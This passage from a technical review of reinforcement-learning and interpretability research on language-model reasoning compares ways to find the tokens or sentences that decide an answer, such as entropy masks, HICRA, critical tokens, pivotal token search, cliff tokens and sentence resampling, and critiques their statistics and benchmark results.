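The second figure is low mostly because planning tokens are rare. By this definition, a 1,000-token trace has 300 high-entropy tokens. If fewer than 30 of those are planning tokens, and they are more than half of all planning tokens, the trace has fewer than 60 planning tokens. Even if all of these had high entropy, they would make up less than a fifth of the 300. By chance alone, 30 percent of planning tokens would have high entropy, so a figure above 50 percent is a real association.

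The overlap doesn't show which tokens change the answer. A wrong calculation token can make a solution incorrect, and a model can write "let's try a different approach" without making progress. Wang, Xu and colleagues classify phrases by their wording and frequency and don't compare the outcomes of alternatives.

They do find that planning changes during training. In several models, perplexity (a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text) first fell quickly for execution tokens. The models then used a wider variety of planning phrases while their accuracy and response length rose. When GPT-4o sorted failed solutions by cause, planning and strategy errors had declined more than other errors. The first phase, in which perplexity fell quickly, was short or absent in some stronger models.

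Their training method, HICRA, builds on this. It adds 20 percent of the advantage's size to the advantage of each planning token:

A′ = A + 0.2 · |A|

A planning token's advantage rises from +1 to +1.2 in a correct response and from −1 to −0.8 in a wrong one, so training rewards it more or penalizes it less. Execution tokens keep their usual advantage.

Compared with GRPO with the higher clipping limit, HICRA raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 24.9 to 31.0 percent on AIME 2024 and from 23.8 to 27.6 percent on AIME 2025. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B rose from 68.5 to 73.1 percent and from 60.0 to 65.1 percent on the same two tests. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 8.9 to 8.3 percent on AIME 2024 and from 27.2 to 25.8 percent on Minerva, a science and mathematics test.

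HICRA also did better than an entropy bonus applied to all tokens. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Base scored 80.2 percent with HICRA, 77.6 percent with GRPO and 57.4 percent with the entropy bonus. The bonus scored lowest even though it increased token entropy, which is further evidence that higher entropy alone doesn't improve reasoning.

The main baselines don't include the entropy mask, so these results can't show whether planning tokens are a better choice than high-entropy ones. HICRA's formula also gives the model an incentive to write planning phrases whether or not they help. Ordinary advantages in a group average zero, but HICRA's advantages for planning tokens average above zero whenever the group has both right and wrong responses. In a group with equal numbers of each, planning tokens get +1.2 in right responses and −0.8 in wrong ones, for an average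 of +0.2. A fair test would give the same bonus to an unrelated set of equally common words.

### Repeating the experiment on other models

Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Matter?*, moved the mask's code into their own GRPO setup and trained three Qwen2.5 base models. They averaged the scores over three years of AIME and three years of AMC, an easier competition. The mask lowered the average from 12.15 to 11.64 percent at 1.5 billion parameters and from 18.53 to 17.86 percent at 3 billion, but raised it from 29.05 to 29.88 percent at 7 billion.

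These differences are small, but the pattern fits Wang and colleagues' claim that larger models benefit more. However, all three of Lv and colleagues' models wrote slightly shorter responses with the mask, whereas the Qwen3 models wrote much longer ones. Lv and colleagues limited responses to 4,096 tokens, a fifth of the Qwen3 limit, so their models had less room to benefit from longer reasoning.

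Zhao and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-8B-Base are closer to the original. They ran Wang and colleagues' released script, then applied the same selection rule in their own DAPO setup, where they tried ranking tokens across the whole batch and, separately, within each response. The table shows percent accuracy averaged over three late checkpoints.

| Training method | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
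|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO with all tokens | 83.0 | 24.4 | 17.7 |
| Mask, released script | 82.7 | 30.2 | 23.6 |
| Mask in the DAPO setup, whole batch | 74.1 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Mask in the DAPO setup, each response | 82.5 | 32.2 | 26.3 |

The released script beat ordinary DAPO by about six points on both AIME tests, far more than Wang and colleagues found for an 8B model. This seems to count against the idea that a model of that size lacks the capacity to benefit, but the script also differs from Zhao and colleagues' DAPO run in other settings, such as weight decay and how it checks answers. When Zhao and colleagues changed only the selection rule and ranked tokens across the batch, the model did worse than DAPO on all three tests.

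Ranking within each response was 8 to 13 points better than ranking across the batch. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a batch-wide cut selects more tokens from long, uncertain responses, which are mostly wrong, and fewer from confident, correct ones. In the worked example, if "Add first: 18." had two more very uncertain tokens, they would take both places and the correct response would get no update.

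With the per-response cut, 25.5 percent of responses on AIME 2024 at the final checkpoint reached the length limit without an answer, compared with 4.6 percent for DAPO. Zhao and colleagues think that masking removes the small updates that teach a model to finish, since the tokens that close a solution and state the answer are usually predictable. This may also help explain why responses grew longer in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

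Each version of the mask in this table was run only once, and another experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests interpreting the results with caution. Their own method weights tokens by entropy. As a control, they randomly shuffled the weights within each response at every step, which on average treats all tokens alike. The result should resemble training with equal weights and otherwise similar settings, but the shuffled run scored 84.9 percent on MATH500 and the equal-weight run scored 71.3 percent. Either random weighting helps for a reason unrelated to forks, or single runs can differ by more than most of the effects in the table. The standard deviation of the three DAPO runs on MATH500, 10.7 points, supports the second explanation.

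### Choosing tokens by measured effect

Zhao and colleagues base their method, CreditFilter, on directly measuring how much choices at uncertain positions affect success. They define the forking value of a position as the variance of the success probability across the tokens the model might write there. In the worked example, "Multiply" always succeeds and "Add" always fails, so the forking value of the first position is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

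They prove that the expected forking values along a response add up to V(1 − V), where V is the prompt's success probability. In the example V is 0.6, so the total is also 0.24, all of it at the first token. For a prompt that the model solves half the time, the total is 0.25 over a trace of perhaps thousands of tokens, so only a few of them can have large effects.

The forking value is the product of two quantities. The first is the chance that two independent draws of the next token differ, which follows directly from the model's next-token probabilities. The second is how much the choice matters when the draws differ, measured as half the average squared gap in success probability between the two tokens. Estimating this second quantity requires rollouts from several alternative tokens.

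In correct responses from Qwen3-8B-Base, the top 10 percent of positions by entropy held half of the forking value, and the top 20 percent held 68 percent. In wrong responses, the top 20 percent held 63 percent. This concentration supports Wang and colleagues' choice of tokens better than any training score does. In correct responses, positions in the top 20 percent had about eight times the average forking value of the other positions, though the others still held about a third of the total.

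Most of this concentration comes from the first quantity. When the draws differed, a choice at a more uncertain position mattered no more than one at a less uncertain position over most of the range that the team could measure well. The main exception was the top 0.25 percent, about two tokens per response, where the consequence was about six times as large as between the top 2.5 and top 20 percent. High entropy therefore indicates where the model might write something else, but choices have unusually large consequences only at the very top of the ranking.

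CreditFilter replaces the hard cutoff with smooth weights. A token's weight halves for every 10 percentage points it ranks lower in entropy within a correct response, and for every 14 within a wrong one. The method also reduces the credit for correct answers to questions the model usually solves. Over three pairs of runs, it averaged 32.6 percent on AIME 2024 and 25.8 on AIME 2025, compared with 22.1 and 16.7 for DAPO. CreditFilter's responses were longer, so it trained on about twice as many tokens, but it still led when the methods were compared at the same number of training tokens. A version that kept the other features but used a hard top 20 percent cutoff did about as well, so the gain doesn't seem to depend on the smooth weights.

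### Choosing by probability, sentence or attention

Entropy treats all the alternatives at a position alike, but an update depends on which one the model wrote. Lv and colleagues therefore combine entropy H with the probability p of the written token:

RSI = 1 + ln p / H

They call this the relative surprisal index. It is zero when the token is exactly as surprising as the average draw at that position, positive when it is less surprising, and negative when it is more surprising. Their method trains only on tokens with an index between −6 and an upper limit of 0.8, 0.9 or 0.95, depending on the model. This removes very predictable tokens and extremely unlikely ones. In the worked example, "Multiply" scores 0.24 and "Add" scores −0.36. A limit of 0.8 keeps the first two tokens of each response, while a limit of 0.95 keeps all ten.

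The method beat GRPO by 2.10, 3.30 and 2.19 points on the three Qwen2.5 models, while the entropy mask changed scores by −0.51, −0.67 and +0.83. But the method's gains are for whichever of three upper limits scored best for each model on the same benchmarks used for the final scores. With the worst limit, the gains were 0.40, 0.78 and 0.08. The index may still be useful, but the larger gains probably overstate its advantage.

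Lv and colleagues selected tokens by probability alone, training only on those with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 or in one of two narrower bands. Training on any of the three bands scored below GRPO at every model size, by 0.7 to 4.9 points. One likely reason is that a fixed band can keep one alternative at a position and discard another, whereas an entropy mask keeps or drops them all. If the choices have probabilities of 85, 9 and 6 percent, the widest band includes the first but never the other two, even when one of them leads to the right answer.

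Uncertain tokens also tend to occur close together. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) uses entropy to choose where to branch into new responses during training. When it selected individual tokens, the branching points clustered in one narrow stretch of the trace, so the extra responses explored much the same decision. Measuring entropy over whole sentences spread the branching points more evenly.

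*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* selects tokens by how widely their attention spreads over earlier text. Training only on selected subsets of tokens exposed different kinds of failure. According to the paper, responses can become too short or the reasoning unstable, even when some high-entropy tokens carry a useful signal. The paper therefore tests a softer rule that reweights tokens without excluding any.

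## Resampling tokens to find where success is won or lost

Neither entropy nor attention shows what a model would have answered if it had written a different token. To find out, several teams have cut traces at successive positions, run rollouts from each cut and looked for the tokens where the results change.

### How success changes along a trace

Let V_t be the success probability after the first t tokens of a trace. The effect of token t is

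Δ_t = V_t − V_(t−1)

V_(t−1) is the success probability averaged over every token the model might write at position t, while V_t is the success probability given the token it did write. In the previous section's example, the success probability starts at 0.6. The model writes "Multiply" 60 percent of the time, which raises the probability by 0.4, and "Add" 40 percent of the time, which lowers it by 0.6. The changes average to zero when weighted by how often the model writes each word, and the same is true at every position in any trace.

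The changes in the probability of success along a trace also add up to a fixed total. This probability ends at 100% for a correct trace and 0% for a wrong one, so if a model solves a problem half the time, it falls by exactly 50 percentage points overall in each wrong trace. It is an open question whether that drop happens at one token or gradually over hundreds.

### Resampling every likely alternative

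In *Forking Paths*, Bigelow and colleagues start from a single response that GPT-3.5 wrote by greedy decoding. At each position, they list up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5 percent. They insert each one in turn, sample 30 completions, and use a second model, Gemini Flash, to extract the final answers. This gives a distribution of answers for each token. They then average these distributions, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, to get the answer distribution at that position.

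They then look for sudden changes along the response. They reduce each position's distribution to one number, its distance from the distribution at the start, and fit a series of straight lines to these numbers. A jump from one line to the next is a change point. A response counts as having one if, given the data, at least one jump is more than nine times as probable as none. Using only the distance can hide a change. For example, if a model starts evenly split between A and B, a shift from certainty about A to certainty about B leaves the distance the same.

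A separate survival analysis estimates how easily the model could have left its path. The hazard h_t at a position is the total probability of the alternatives whose answers differ from the original token's by more than a threshold. For a question with two possible answers, the threshold in the main results amounts to a shift of about 42 points. The chance of passing the first t positions without sampling such an alternative is

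S_t = (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) … (1 − h_t)

The formula printed in the paper is different and would not produce the paper's falling curves. If ten positions each have a hazard of 10 percent, the survival rate after all ten is 35 percent.

The team analysed about 30 questions from each of seven tasks, at a cost of roughly a million tokens, or two dollars, per response.

| Task | Kind of question | Responses with a change point | Mean survival rate |
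|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Tracking a coin | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter | Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA | Mathematics, multiple choice | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | Knowledge, multiple choice | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | Combining several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | Writing a story with one of two endings | 7% | 0.27 |

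One HotpotQA question depends on identifying an actress born on 19 June 1972. Until token 34, the most common answer among resampled completions is Robin Tunney, which is correct. At token 34 the greedy response names Mia Sara instead, and nearly all completions sampled after that give her as the answer. In a GSM8K problem, the most common answer switches between $3,528 and $504 depending on whether the model opens a parenthesis or writes "by". Both answers are wrong (the correct one is 21), so a token can change the most common answer without changing the probability of success.

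The change points are better evidence than the survival rates. CoinFlip had no change points, and Bigelow and colleagues note that the model stayed confident in a single answer throughout most responses without a change point. Yet a survival rate of 0.20 means the model had an 80 percent chance of sampling a token that would sharply shift its answers. If that were true, completions from the start of the response should have given mixed answers.

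Noise may explain the conflict. The paper uses only 30 completions per token and describes weighting each one by its probability. The model already samples likely completions more often, so this weighting counts their probability twice. It can also give a few completions nearly all the weight. If every token in one 100-token completion has a probability of 0.9 and every token in another has 0.8, the first gets about 130,000 times the weight of the second. If the code works as described, 30 completions may carry little more information than one or two.

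### Where the last chance disappears

In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) looked only at wrong solutions, sampled from the base version of Llama-3-8B. They ran 64 rollouts from every token and defined the critical token as the first one after which no rollout succeeds, provided that fewer than 5 percent succeed from any later token. In one example, every rollout fails after the model writes "owed". When they made the model choose another word, such as "paid", it succeeded much more often.

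Resampling identified a critical token in 199 of 200 wrong solutions, but this doesn't show that single tokens cause failures. A wrong solution has no chance of success once it states its answer, so the estimated chance must reach zero and stay there from some token on, even if the actual chance declined gradually.

In a more informative experiment, the team banned the critical token, had the model pick another one at that position, and let it continue. About 30 percent of attempts succeeded. The drop in success probability at the critical token was smaller than 30 points, though, because without the ban the model could still write that token. If it had a 50 percent chance of doing so, its success probability beforehand was only 15 percent.

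Lin and colleagues report that at least one of 64 attempts succeeded for more than 90 percent of the problems. That is a low standard, since a model with a 5 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt would meet it 96 percent of the time.

Critical tokens often differ from the tokens that human annotators marked as errors. The two differed in 65 percent of the GSM8K solutions and 87 percent of those for MATH, a set of competition problems. In MATH, the critical token came before the marked error in 56 cases and after it in 31. A model may therefore lose any real chance of reaching the correct answer before it writes anything false, or make a mistake that it could still correct.

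Since rollouts are too expensive for a whole training set, Lin and colleagues also developed an approximation. They sample many solutions to each problem, then train one copy of the model on correct solutions and another on wrong ones that reach the most common wrong answers. If P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities that these two models give a token, its score s is

ln s = (1 + β) · ln P⁺ − β · ln P⁻ − ln Z

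where β sets the strength of the contrast and Z makes the scores at a position add up to one. A low score marks a likely critical token. Suppose β is 1 and the only options are "owed", with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4 in the two models, and "paid", with 0.9 and 0.6. Before scaling, "owed" gets 0.1²/0.4 = 0.025 and "paid" gets 0.9²/0.6 = 1.35, so their final scores are about 0.02 and 0.98.

On GSM8K, this method needs as little as 0.002 percent of the computation that rollouts need. But the score shows only that a token is more typical of wrong solutions than of right ones. That difference could come from a habit of wording that has no effect on the answer.

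### Pivotal token search

Pivotal token search, Microsoft's method for phi-4, also saves computation but still uses rollouts. It takes a finished solution and compares the success probability at its two ends (*Phi-4 Technical Report*). If the difference is below a set threshold, the search discards the whole stretch. Otherwise, it splits the stretch in two and repeats the comparison on each part. When a part is down to a single token, the search keeps that token if the change in probability is large enough. The report's example uses a threshold of 0.2.

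Suppose a solution has 16 tokens, and its success probability is 0.5 until token 11 lowers it to 0.2, where it stays. The search estimates the probability at the start and the end, then after tokens 8, 12, 10 and 11. This takes six sets of rollouts, compared with 17 for testing every position, including the start. For a solution of 4,208 tokens with one such drop, about 15 sets are enough.

The search can miss tokens whose effects cancel out. In the phi-4 team's illustration, the word "negative" makes success likely and the token "(a" later puts it at risk again. If a stretch contained both and its two ends had similar probabilities, the search would discard it without checking the tokens inside. The report acknowledges the search is guaranteed to find every pivotal token only when success probability moves almost entirely in one direction. It also says the search finds only pivotal tokens,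 but this assumes exact probability estimates. With a limited number of rollouts, some of the tokens it keeps will not be pivotal.

Many pivotal tokens are not mistakes. In one example, phi-4 can either cross-multiply or multiply both sides of an equation by each denominator separately. Both methods are valid, but phi-4 succeeds more often when it cross-multiplies.

The team used these tokens for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two responses. Ordinary DPO compares complete solutions, so an unlikely token can get a strong boost merely because it appears in a correct one. The token "(a" had a probability of 0.12 and endangered a solution that ended up correct, yet full-solution DPO would have reinforced it. The phi-4 team instead paired a single token that raises the success probability with one that lowers it after the same prefix. For an accepted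 token a and a rejected token r, the loss is

L = −ln σ( β · [ ln( p(a)/p₀(a) ) − ln( p(r)/p₀(r) ) ] )

where p is the token's current probability, p₀ its probability before this training, σ the logistic function and β a scaling constant.

The training set had about 250,000 pairs, more than half of them from multiple-choice questions. Training on it raised accuracy from 77.1 to 80.5 percent on MATH and from 47.3 to 53.6 percent on GPQA, the graduate-level science test. A separate round of ordinary DPO, in which GPT-4o judged full responses, reached 77.6 percent on MATH and 52.4 percent on GPQA when used alone. Pivotal pairs were clearly more useful for mathematics, but the two rounds used different questions, numbers of pairs and ways of choosing the better response. A fairer comparison would use the same questions and label complete solutions as right or wrong.

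### How noise limits the search

With 100 rollouts and a success probability near 50 percent, each estimate has a standard error of 5 points, and the difference between two neighbouring estimates has a standard error of about 7, so a drop of 10 points could easily be chance. If the success probability stayed at 50 percent throughout a 4,208-token trace, testing every token with a 5 percent false-positive rate would still flag about 210 of them. To reduce that to a single false alarm, researchers would have to ignore drops smaller than about 25 points, or run about 600 rollouts per token to detect drops of 10.

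Even 100 rollouts for each of the trace's 4,208 tokens would mean 420,800 rollouts. Each rollout would generate half the trace on average, so the search would generate about 885 million tokens. Running 100 rollouts for each of the trace's 144 sentences instead would generate about 30 million.

### A statistical test for cliff tokens

Ko and colleagues designed their definition of a cliff token to allow for this noise. With 64 rollouts per position, a token is a cliff if the estimated success probability v̂ falls by more than

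0.1 + 1.645 · √( [ v̂_(t−1)(1 − v̂_(t−1)) + v̂_t(1 − v̂_t) ] / 64 )

The square root is the standard error of the difference, and 1.645 is the cutoff for a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. The extra 0.1 comes from *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann and colleagues, 2026). According to Ko and colleagues, that paper treats reasoning as steadily progressing if no step lowers the success probability by more than 0.1. For a fall from 0.69 to 0.34, the threshold is about 0.24, so the token qualifies, but a fall from 0.6 to 0.4 is too small.

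The team tested seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 230 mathematics problems, using one trace per model and problem. It found 709 cliffs in 358 of the 1,610 traces. About a third of the traces with a cliff still reached the right answer. In one such trace, from Qwen3-4B, success probability fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at a later one. It rose to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and corrected its arithmetic. The mistake, the value 443, was not at either cliff.

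Ko and colleagues sort cliffs into three types. A *deterministic* cliff is the most likely token at a position with entropy below 0.056 nats, which means the model gave it more than 99 percent probability. An *uncertain* cliff is also the most likely token, but at a position with higher entropy. A *sampled-off* cliff is a less likely token that the model sampled.

The threshold applies to one token at a time and is not adjusted for the number of tokens tested. Where the success probability is steady at 50 percent, about three positions in 1,000 will pass by chance. The 1,610 traces average only 0.44 cliffs each, so a modest number of positions near 50 percent could account for many of the cliffs. The count also depends heavily on the extra margin. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 leaves 202 cliffs, and raising it to 0.4 leaves 80.

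### What happens on fresh rollouts

A separate experiment helps show how many cliffs are real. For the first cliff in each trace, Ko and colleagues ran new rollouts from just before and just after the token. The drop should appear again only if the cliff is real. They report the results separately for each model and benchmark, and for correct and incorrect traces. The last column below averages these results over all the traces with a cliff.

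| Model | Deterministic share of cliffs | Average drop on new rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.9% | 8 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.4% | 10 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 45.2% | 13 points |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 29.8% | 15 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.8% | 24 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0% | 26 points |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.0% | 26 points |

Every cliff showed a drop of at least 18 points in the original rollouts. The three Llama models still show large drops on average, which is strong evidence that single tokens can seriously damage a solution. For the other four models, the average drop is below the minimum for a cliff, so many of their cliffs were probably noise or much smaller than they first appeared.

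Larger models have a higher share of deterministic cliffs, which Ko and colleagues interpret as a shift from sampling errors to errors that a model makes reliably. False alarms could also explain the higher share, because most ordinary tokens are near-certain choices too, so a token flagged by mistake would usually count as a deterministic cliff. The models with the most deterministic cliffs also tend to have the smallest drops, which is what we would expect if most of these cliffs are noise.

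They also compared their cliffs with Lin and colleagues' critical tokens. Cutting wrong traces just before the first cliff led to more correct answers than cutting just before the critical token in 18 of 19 comparisons. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, a set of grade-school problems, the success rate was 43.4 percent with cliffs and 11.5 percent with critical tokens. This follows largely from the definitions. A token can't be a cliff unless the estimated success probability before it is at least 18 percent, while the probability before a critical token may already be small.

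### Training on single tokens

Ko and colleagues then trained models to avoid cliffs, using the same kind of single-token DPO as the phi-4 team. They found cliffs in solutions to the GSM8K training problems, ran 64 rollouts from each of the ten most likely tokens at those positions, and paired each cliff with alternatives that did not cause a drop. They compared this with ordinary DPO and with Lin and colleagues' cDPO, which penalises tokens that the two-model contrast marks as critical. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B in percent.

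| Training | GSM8K | GSM1K | MATH500 | Tokens trained on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2 | 78.2 | 48.1 | – |
| Ordinary DPO | 83.2 | 78.4 | 47.6 | 1,952,191 |
| cDPO | 84.7 | 81.7 | 49.1 | 3,232,251 |
| Deterministic cliffs | 82.1 | 78.1 | 48.5 | 5,618 |
| Uncertain cliffs | 84.6 | 79.6 | 50.8 | 20,848 |
| Sampled-off cliffs | 83.1 | 78.3 | 49.1 | 13,236 |

Training on uncertain cliffs beat ordinary DPO on all three tests with about 1 percent as many tokens. But finding those tokens took far more computation than the training, so the method doesn't save computation overall. It did no better than cDPO on GSM8K and worse on GSM1K. Its lead over cDPO on MATH500 is small enough to be due to chance, since cDPO's score there has a standard error of 1.4 points.

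Deterministic cliffs were of little use. Ko and colleagues attribute this to DPO, which can hardly change the probability of a token when it is already above 99 percent. In their tests, DPO lowered the average probability of deterministic cliffs by at most 0.06 points. If many of these cliffs are false alarms, there was also little to learn from them.

### Running fewer rollouts

Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, looked for ways to reduce the computation needed for resampling. According to the paper, an AI agent did the research and wrote the first draft under human direction. The study used 100 multiple-choice questions, resampling Llama-3-8B at every token and a distilled DeepSeek model at every sentence. For two questions, it increased the number of completions to 1,000 per likely token. The curves of answer probabilities became smooth almost everywhere, changing sharply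 at only a few forks. Noise fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of completions, as standard sampling theory predicts.

This supports the idea that a few tokens matter much more than the rest. It also means that most of the jaggedness in a curve based on 30 completions, the number used in the original *Forking Paths* study, is sampling noise.

*Forking Fast* smooths the estimates obtained by resampling. An algorithm first divides the trace at likely forks, then averages the estimates at neighbouring positions within each segment. Smoothed estimates from 30 completions at every fourth token were about as accurate as unsmoothed estimates from 100 completions. Combining wider spacing with smoothing cut the total computation to an eighth, with only a small increase in error.

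The savings come mainly from the flat stretches between forks. When the spacing grew from 4 to 16 tokens, the error near forks rose from 0.07 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the paper describes as effectively missing the fork. On the 21 questions with the largest forks, the smoothed estimates were slightly worse than the raw ones. A coarse first pass followed by dense sampling around suspected forks might do better, and the paper suggests choosing positions adaptively as future work.

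Ko and colleagues found that checking every fourth token caught 41 percent of their cliffs. They attribute the misses to drops that recover within the same four tokens. If these recoveries were real, they should become more common over longer stretches, and wider spacing should catch far fewer cliffs. Yet checking every 32nd token still caught 35 percent. Noise fits this pattern better, because a low estimate caused by chance usually disappears at the next token, whatever the spacing.

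### Whether outcome-changing tokens have high entropy

Ko and colleagues' data provide the most direct test. One version of their analysis divides tokens at an entropy of 0.325 nats. Depending on the model, 14 to 25 percent of all tokens are above this threshold, roughly the share that Wang and colleagues train on, compared with 42 to 85 percent of cliffs. In Qwen3-8B, 22 percent of all tokens and 44 percent of cliffs are above it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures are 22 and 72 percent.

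Outcome-changing tokens therefore tend to have high entropy. The true association is probably stronger than it appears in these figures, because false alarms can occur at any position and most positions have low entropy. Some association is inevitable, since a near-certain token can't change the success probability much. *Forking Paths* also excludes the lowest-entropy positions by design, because it tests only alternatives with a probability of at least 5 percent, and any position with such an alternative has an entropy of at least 0.2 nats.

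Two tokens in the phi-4 illustration fall on opposite sides of Wang and colleagues' top-20-percent entropy threshold of 0.672 nats, although the threshold comes from another model. At "negative", which rescued the solution, the model had a 31 percent chance of writing that token and a 66 percent chance of writing "product", so the entropy was at least 0.74 nats. At "(a", which endangered the solution, the chances were 12 percent for that token and 88 percent for the most likely one, so the entropy was only 0.37 nats. A filter with this threshold would keep "negative" and discard "(a".

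Lin and colleagues classified their critical tokens by type but did not measure their entropy. Numbers and mathematical operators made up 45 of the 100 tokens from GSM8K and 56 of the 100 from MATH. Function words, which include most connectives, made up 18 and 23. This mix looks very different from Wang and colleagues' list of high-entropy words, such as "however" and "suppose", but a digit can be predictable in most places and still decide the answer in the few where it is not. Numbers are also more likely to meet Lin and colleagues' definition of a critical token, because the last chance of success often disappears when the model writes a wrong result.

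Most high-entropy tokens don't measurably change the outcome. A 500-token trace has about 100 tokens in the top 20 percent by entropy, while Ko and colleagues found fewer than one cliff for every two traces. Their test detects only large drops, so more tokens must have some influence. Even so, high entropy alone is a poor reason to expect a particular token to decide the answer.

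## Resampling sentences to measure their effect on the answer

Bogdan and colleagues applied resampling to whole sentences instead of single tokens. They found that sentences in which the model makes a plan or expresses doubt shift the final answer more than sentences in which it calculates. When they used a simpler method, interrupting the model and making it answer immediately, calculations ranked highest.

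### Twenty traces and eight types of sentence

Bogdan and colleagues selected ten hard problems from MATH and, for each, took one correct and one incorrect trace from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, sampled at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. At 100 rollouts per sentence, the 20 traces require about 290,000 rollouts. The analysis covers each trace only up to the point where the model settles on an answer, after which more than 98 percent of rollouts agree.

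GPT-4o labelled each sentence by its function in the solution. All the examples below, except the one for final answer emission, come from the trace about the hexadecimal (base-16) number 66666.

| Type | What the sentence does | Example | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active computation | Calculates or rearranges expressions | "So, 6×65536=393216" | 32.7% |
| Fact retrieval | Recalls a fact, a formula or a detail of the problem | "Each digit represents a power of 16." | 20.1% |
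| Plan generation | States or chooses a course of action | "Let's try that approach to cross-verify." | 15.5% |
| Uncertainty management | Expresses doubt, re-evaluates or backtracks | "There's a discrepancy here." | 14.0% |
| Problem setup | Restates the problem | "I need to find out how many bits…" | 2.4% |
| Final answer emission | States the answer | "Therefore, the answer is…" | 0.7% |
| Result consolidation | Collects or summarises results | "That's five digits in total." | most of the rest, with self-checking |
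| Self-checking | Verifies earlier steps | "Wait, let me check my calculations again." | see above |

Some of the labels are debatable. GPT-4o labelled "Ah, perhaps because leading zeros are not counted" as plan generation, although the sentence explains a discrepancy and doesn't propose a next step. It labelled "Let me check that" as uncertainty management rather than self-checking. The prompt also let GPT-4o give a sentence several labels, but the results count each sentence under only one label.

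Bogdan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the labels from the model's internal activations. On problems left out of training, it scored 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the labels track a consistent difference between sentences. But the classifier could be relying on words like "wait", so this doesn't confirm that GPT-4o judged each sentence's function correctly.

### Forcing an early answer

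To force an answer, the researchers stop the trace after a sentence, add the words "Therefore, the final answer is" and have the model fill in the blank. They do this 100 times at every sentence. If F_i is the distribution of forced answers after sentence i, the sentence's forced-answer importance is the KL divergence between the distributions before and after it:

D( F_(i−1) ‖ F_i )

Active computation sentences had the highest average effect on the answer. A model that has to answer immediately can use only what it has already written and what it can work out without writing more. A sentence that states a new result immediately changes what the model can use, while one that proposes a method usually doesn't.

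Bogdan and colleagues see this as the method's main weakness. Suppose a solution depends on a result that the model reliably derives near the end. Forced answers will be wrong at every earlier point, including just after the sentence that committed the model to the right approach. The method therefore gives all the credit to the last lines of arithmetic and none to that sentence.

Forced answers are still useful for finding where in the trace the answer becomes available, which matters for shortening traces. This fits the compression experiments described earlier, in which numbers alone recovered almost all the accuracy.

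### Letting the model continue

The alternative is to let the model finish its reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues compare two sets of 100 rollouts for each sentence S_i. One set keeps the trace up to and including S_i. The other keeps it only up to the previous sentence, so the model writes a replacement, T_i, and continues from there. If A_i is the distribution of final answers with the original sentence and A′_i the distribution with replacements, the *resampling importance* is

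R_i = D( A′_i ‖ A_i )

The rollouts that keep sentence 12, for example, are also the rollouts that replace sentence 13, so each sentence needs only one new set of rollouts. The replacements are on-policy, meaning the model could plausibly have written them at that point. Resampling therefore avoids the artificial interruption of a forced answer.

Resampling can attribute to a plan the effect that its resulting calculations have on the answer. It attributes little effect to a calculation if the model would have reached the same result anyway.

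But the model often replaces a sentence with one that says the same thing. Suppose a sentence proposes a plan that leads to the right answer 80 percent of the time, while any other plan does so only 20 percent of the time. If 90 percent of the replacements propose the same plan, the success rate without the original sentence is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74 percent. With answers scored only as right or wrong, the sentence's resampling importance is about 0.01 nats, although the choice of plan changes the success rate by 60 percentage points.

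### Keeping only replacements with a different meaning

Counterfactual importance solves this by ignoring rollouts in which the replacement resembles the original:

I_i = D( A′_i given T_i ≉ S_i ‖ A_i )

The symbol ≉ means "not similar to". In the example, this compares 20 percent with 80 percent and gives 0.83 nats.

To decide which sentences are similar, Bogdan and colleagues use a small language model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which converts each sentence into a vector of 384 numbers. The similarity of two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

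cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Identical sentences have a similarity of 1. A replacement counts as different if its similarity to the original is below 0.8, the median over all pairs of original and replacement sentences. About half of all replacements therefore pass the filter, but the share varies by sentence type. Planning and uncertainty sentences get different replacements more often than computation and problem-setup sentences do.

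Apart from noise, plain resampling should underestimate the importance of sentences whose replacements are usually similar, as in the example, though Bogdan and colleagues suggest that it may overestimate it. If similar replacements lead to the same answers as the original, and a share q of replacements are similar, then R_i can be at most (1 − q) · I_i.

Resampling importance, like Zhao and colleagues' forking value described earlier, reflects both the chance that the model writes something else and the consequences when it does. Counterfactual importance reflects only the consequences, so a sentence can score high on it even if the model would write an equivalent sentence 99 times out of 100. Counterfactual importance is therefore useful for explaining why a trace reached its answer, but less useful for predicting where separate runs will diverge.

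The filter probably works worst for calculations. The line "419,424+6=419,430" and a copy with one wrong digit in the result are almost identical, so their similarity is likely to be above 0.8, and the filter would treat them as having the same meaning. It may therefore discard the replacements that would show whether a calculation matters. It can also make the reverse mistake and count a reworded plan as a different one. The only justification for the 0.8 cutoff is that it is the median similarity.

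### Plans and doubts rank above calculations

Sentences that generate plans or manage uncertainty had higher average counterfactual importance than sentences that retrieve facts or compute. Sentences that set up the problem ranked moderately high, self-checking sentences ranked lower, and sentences that state the final answer ranked lowest.

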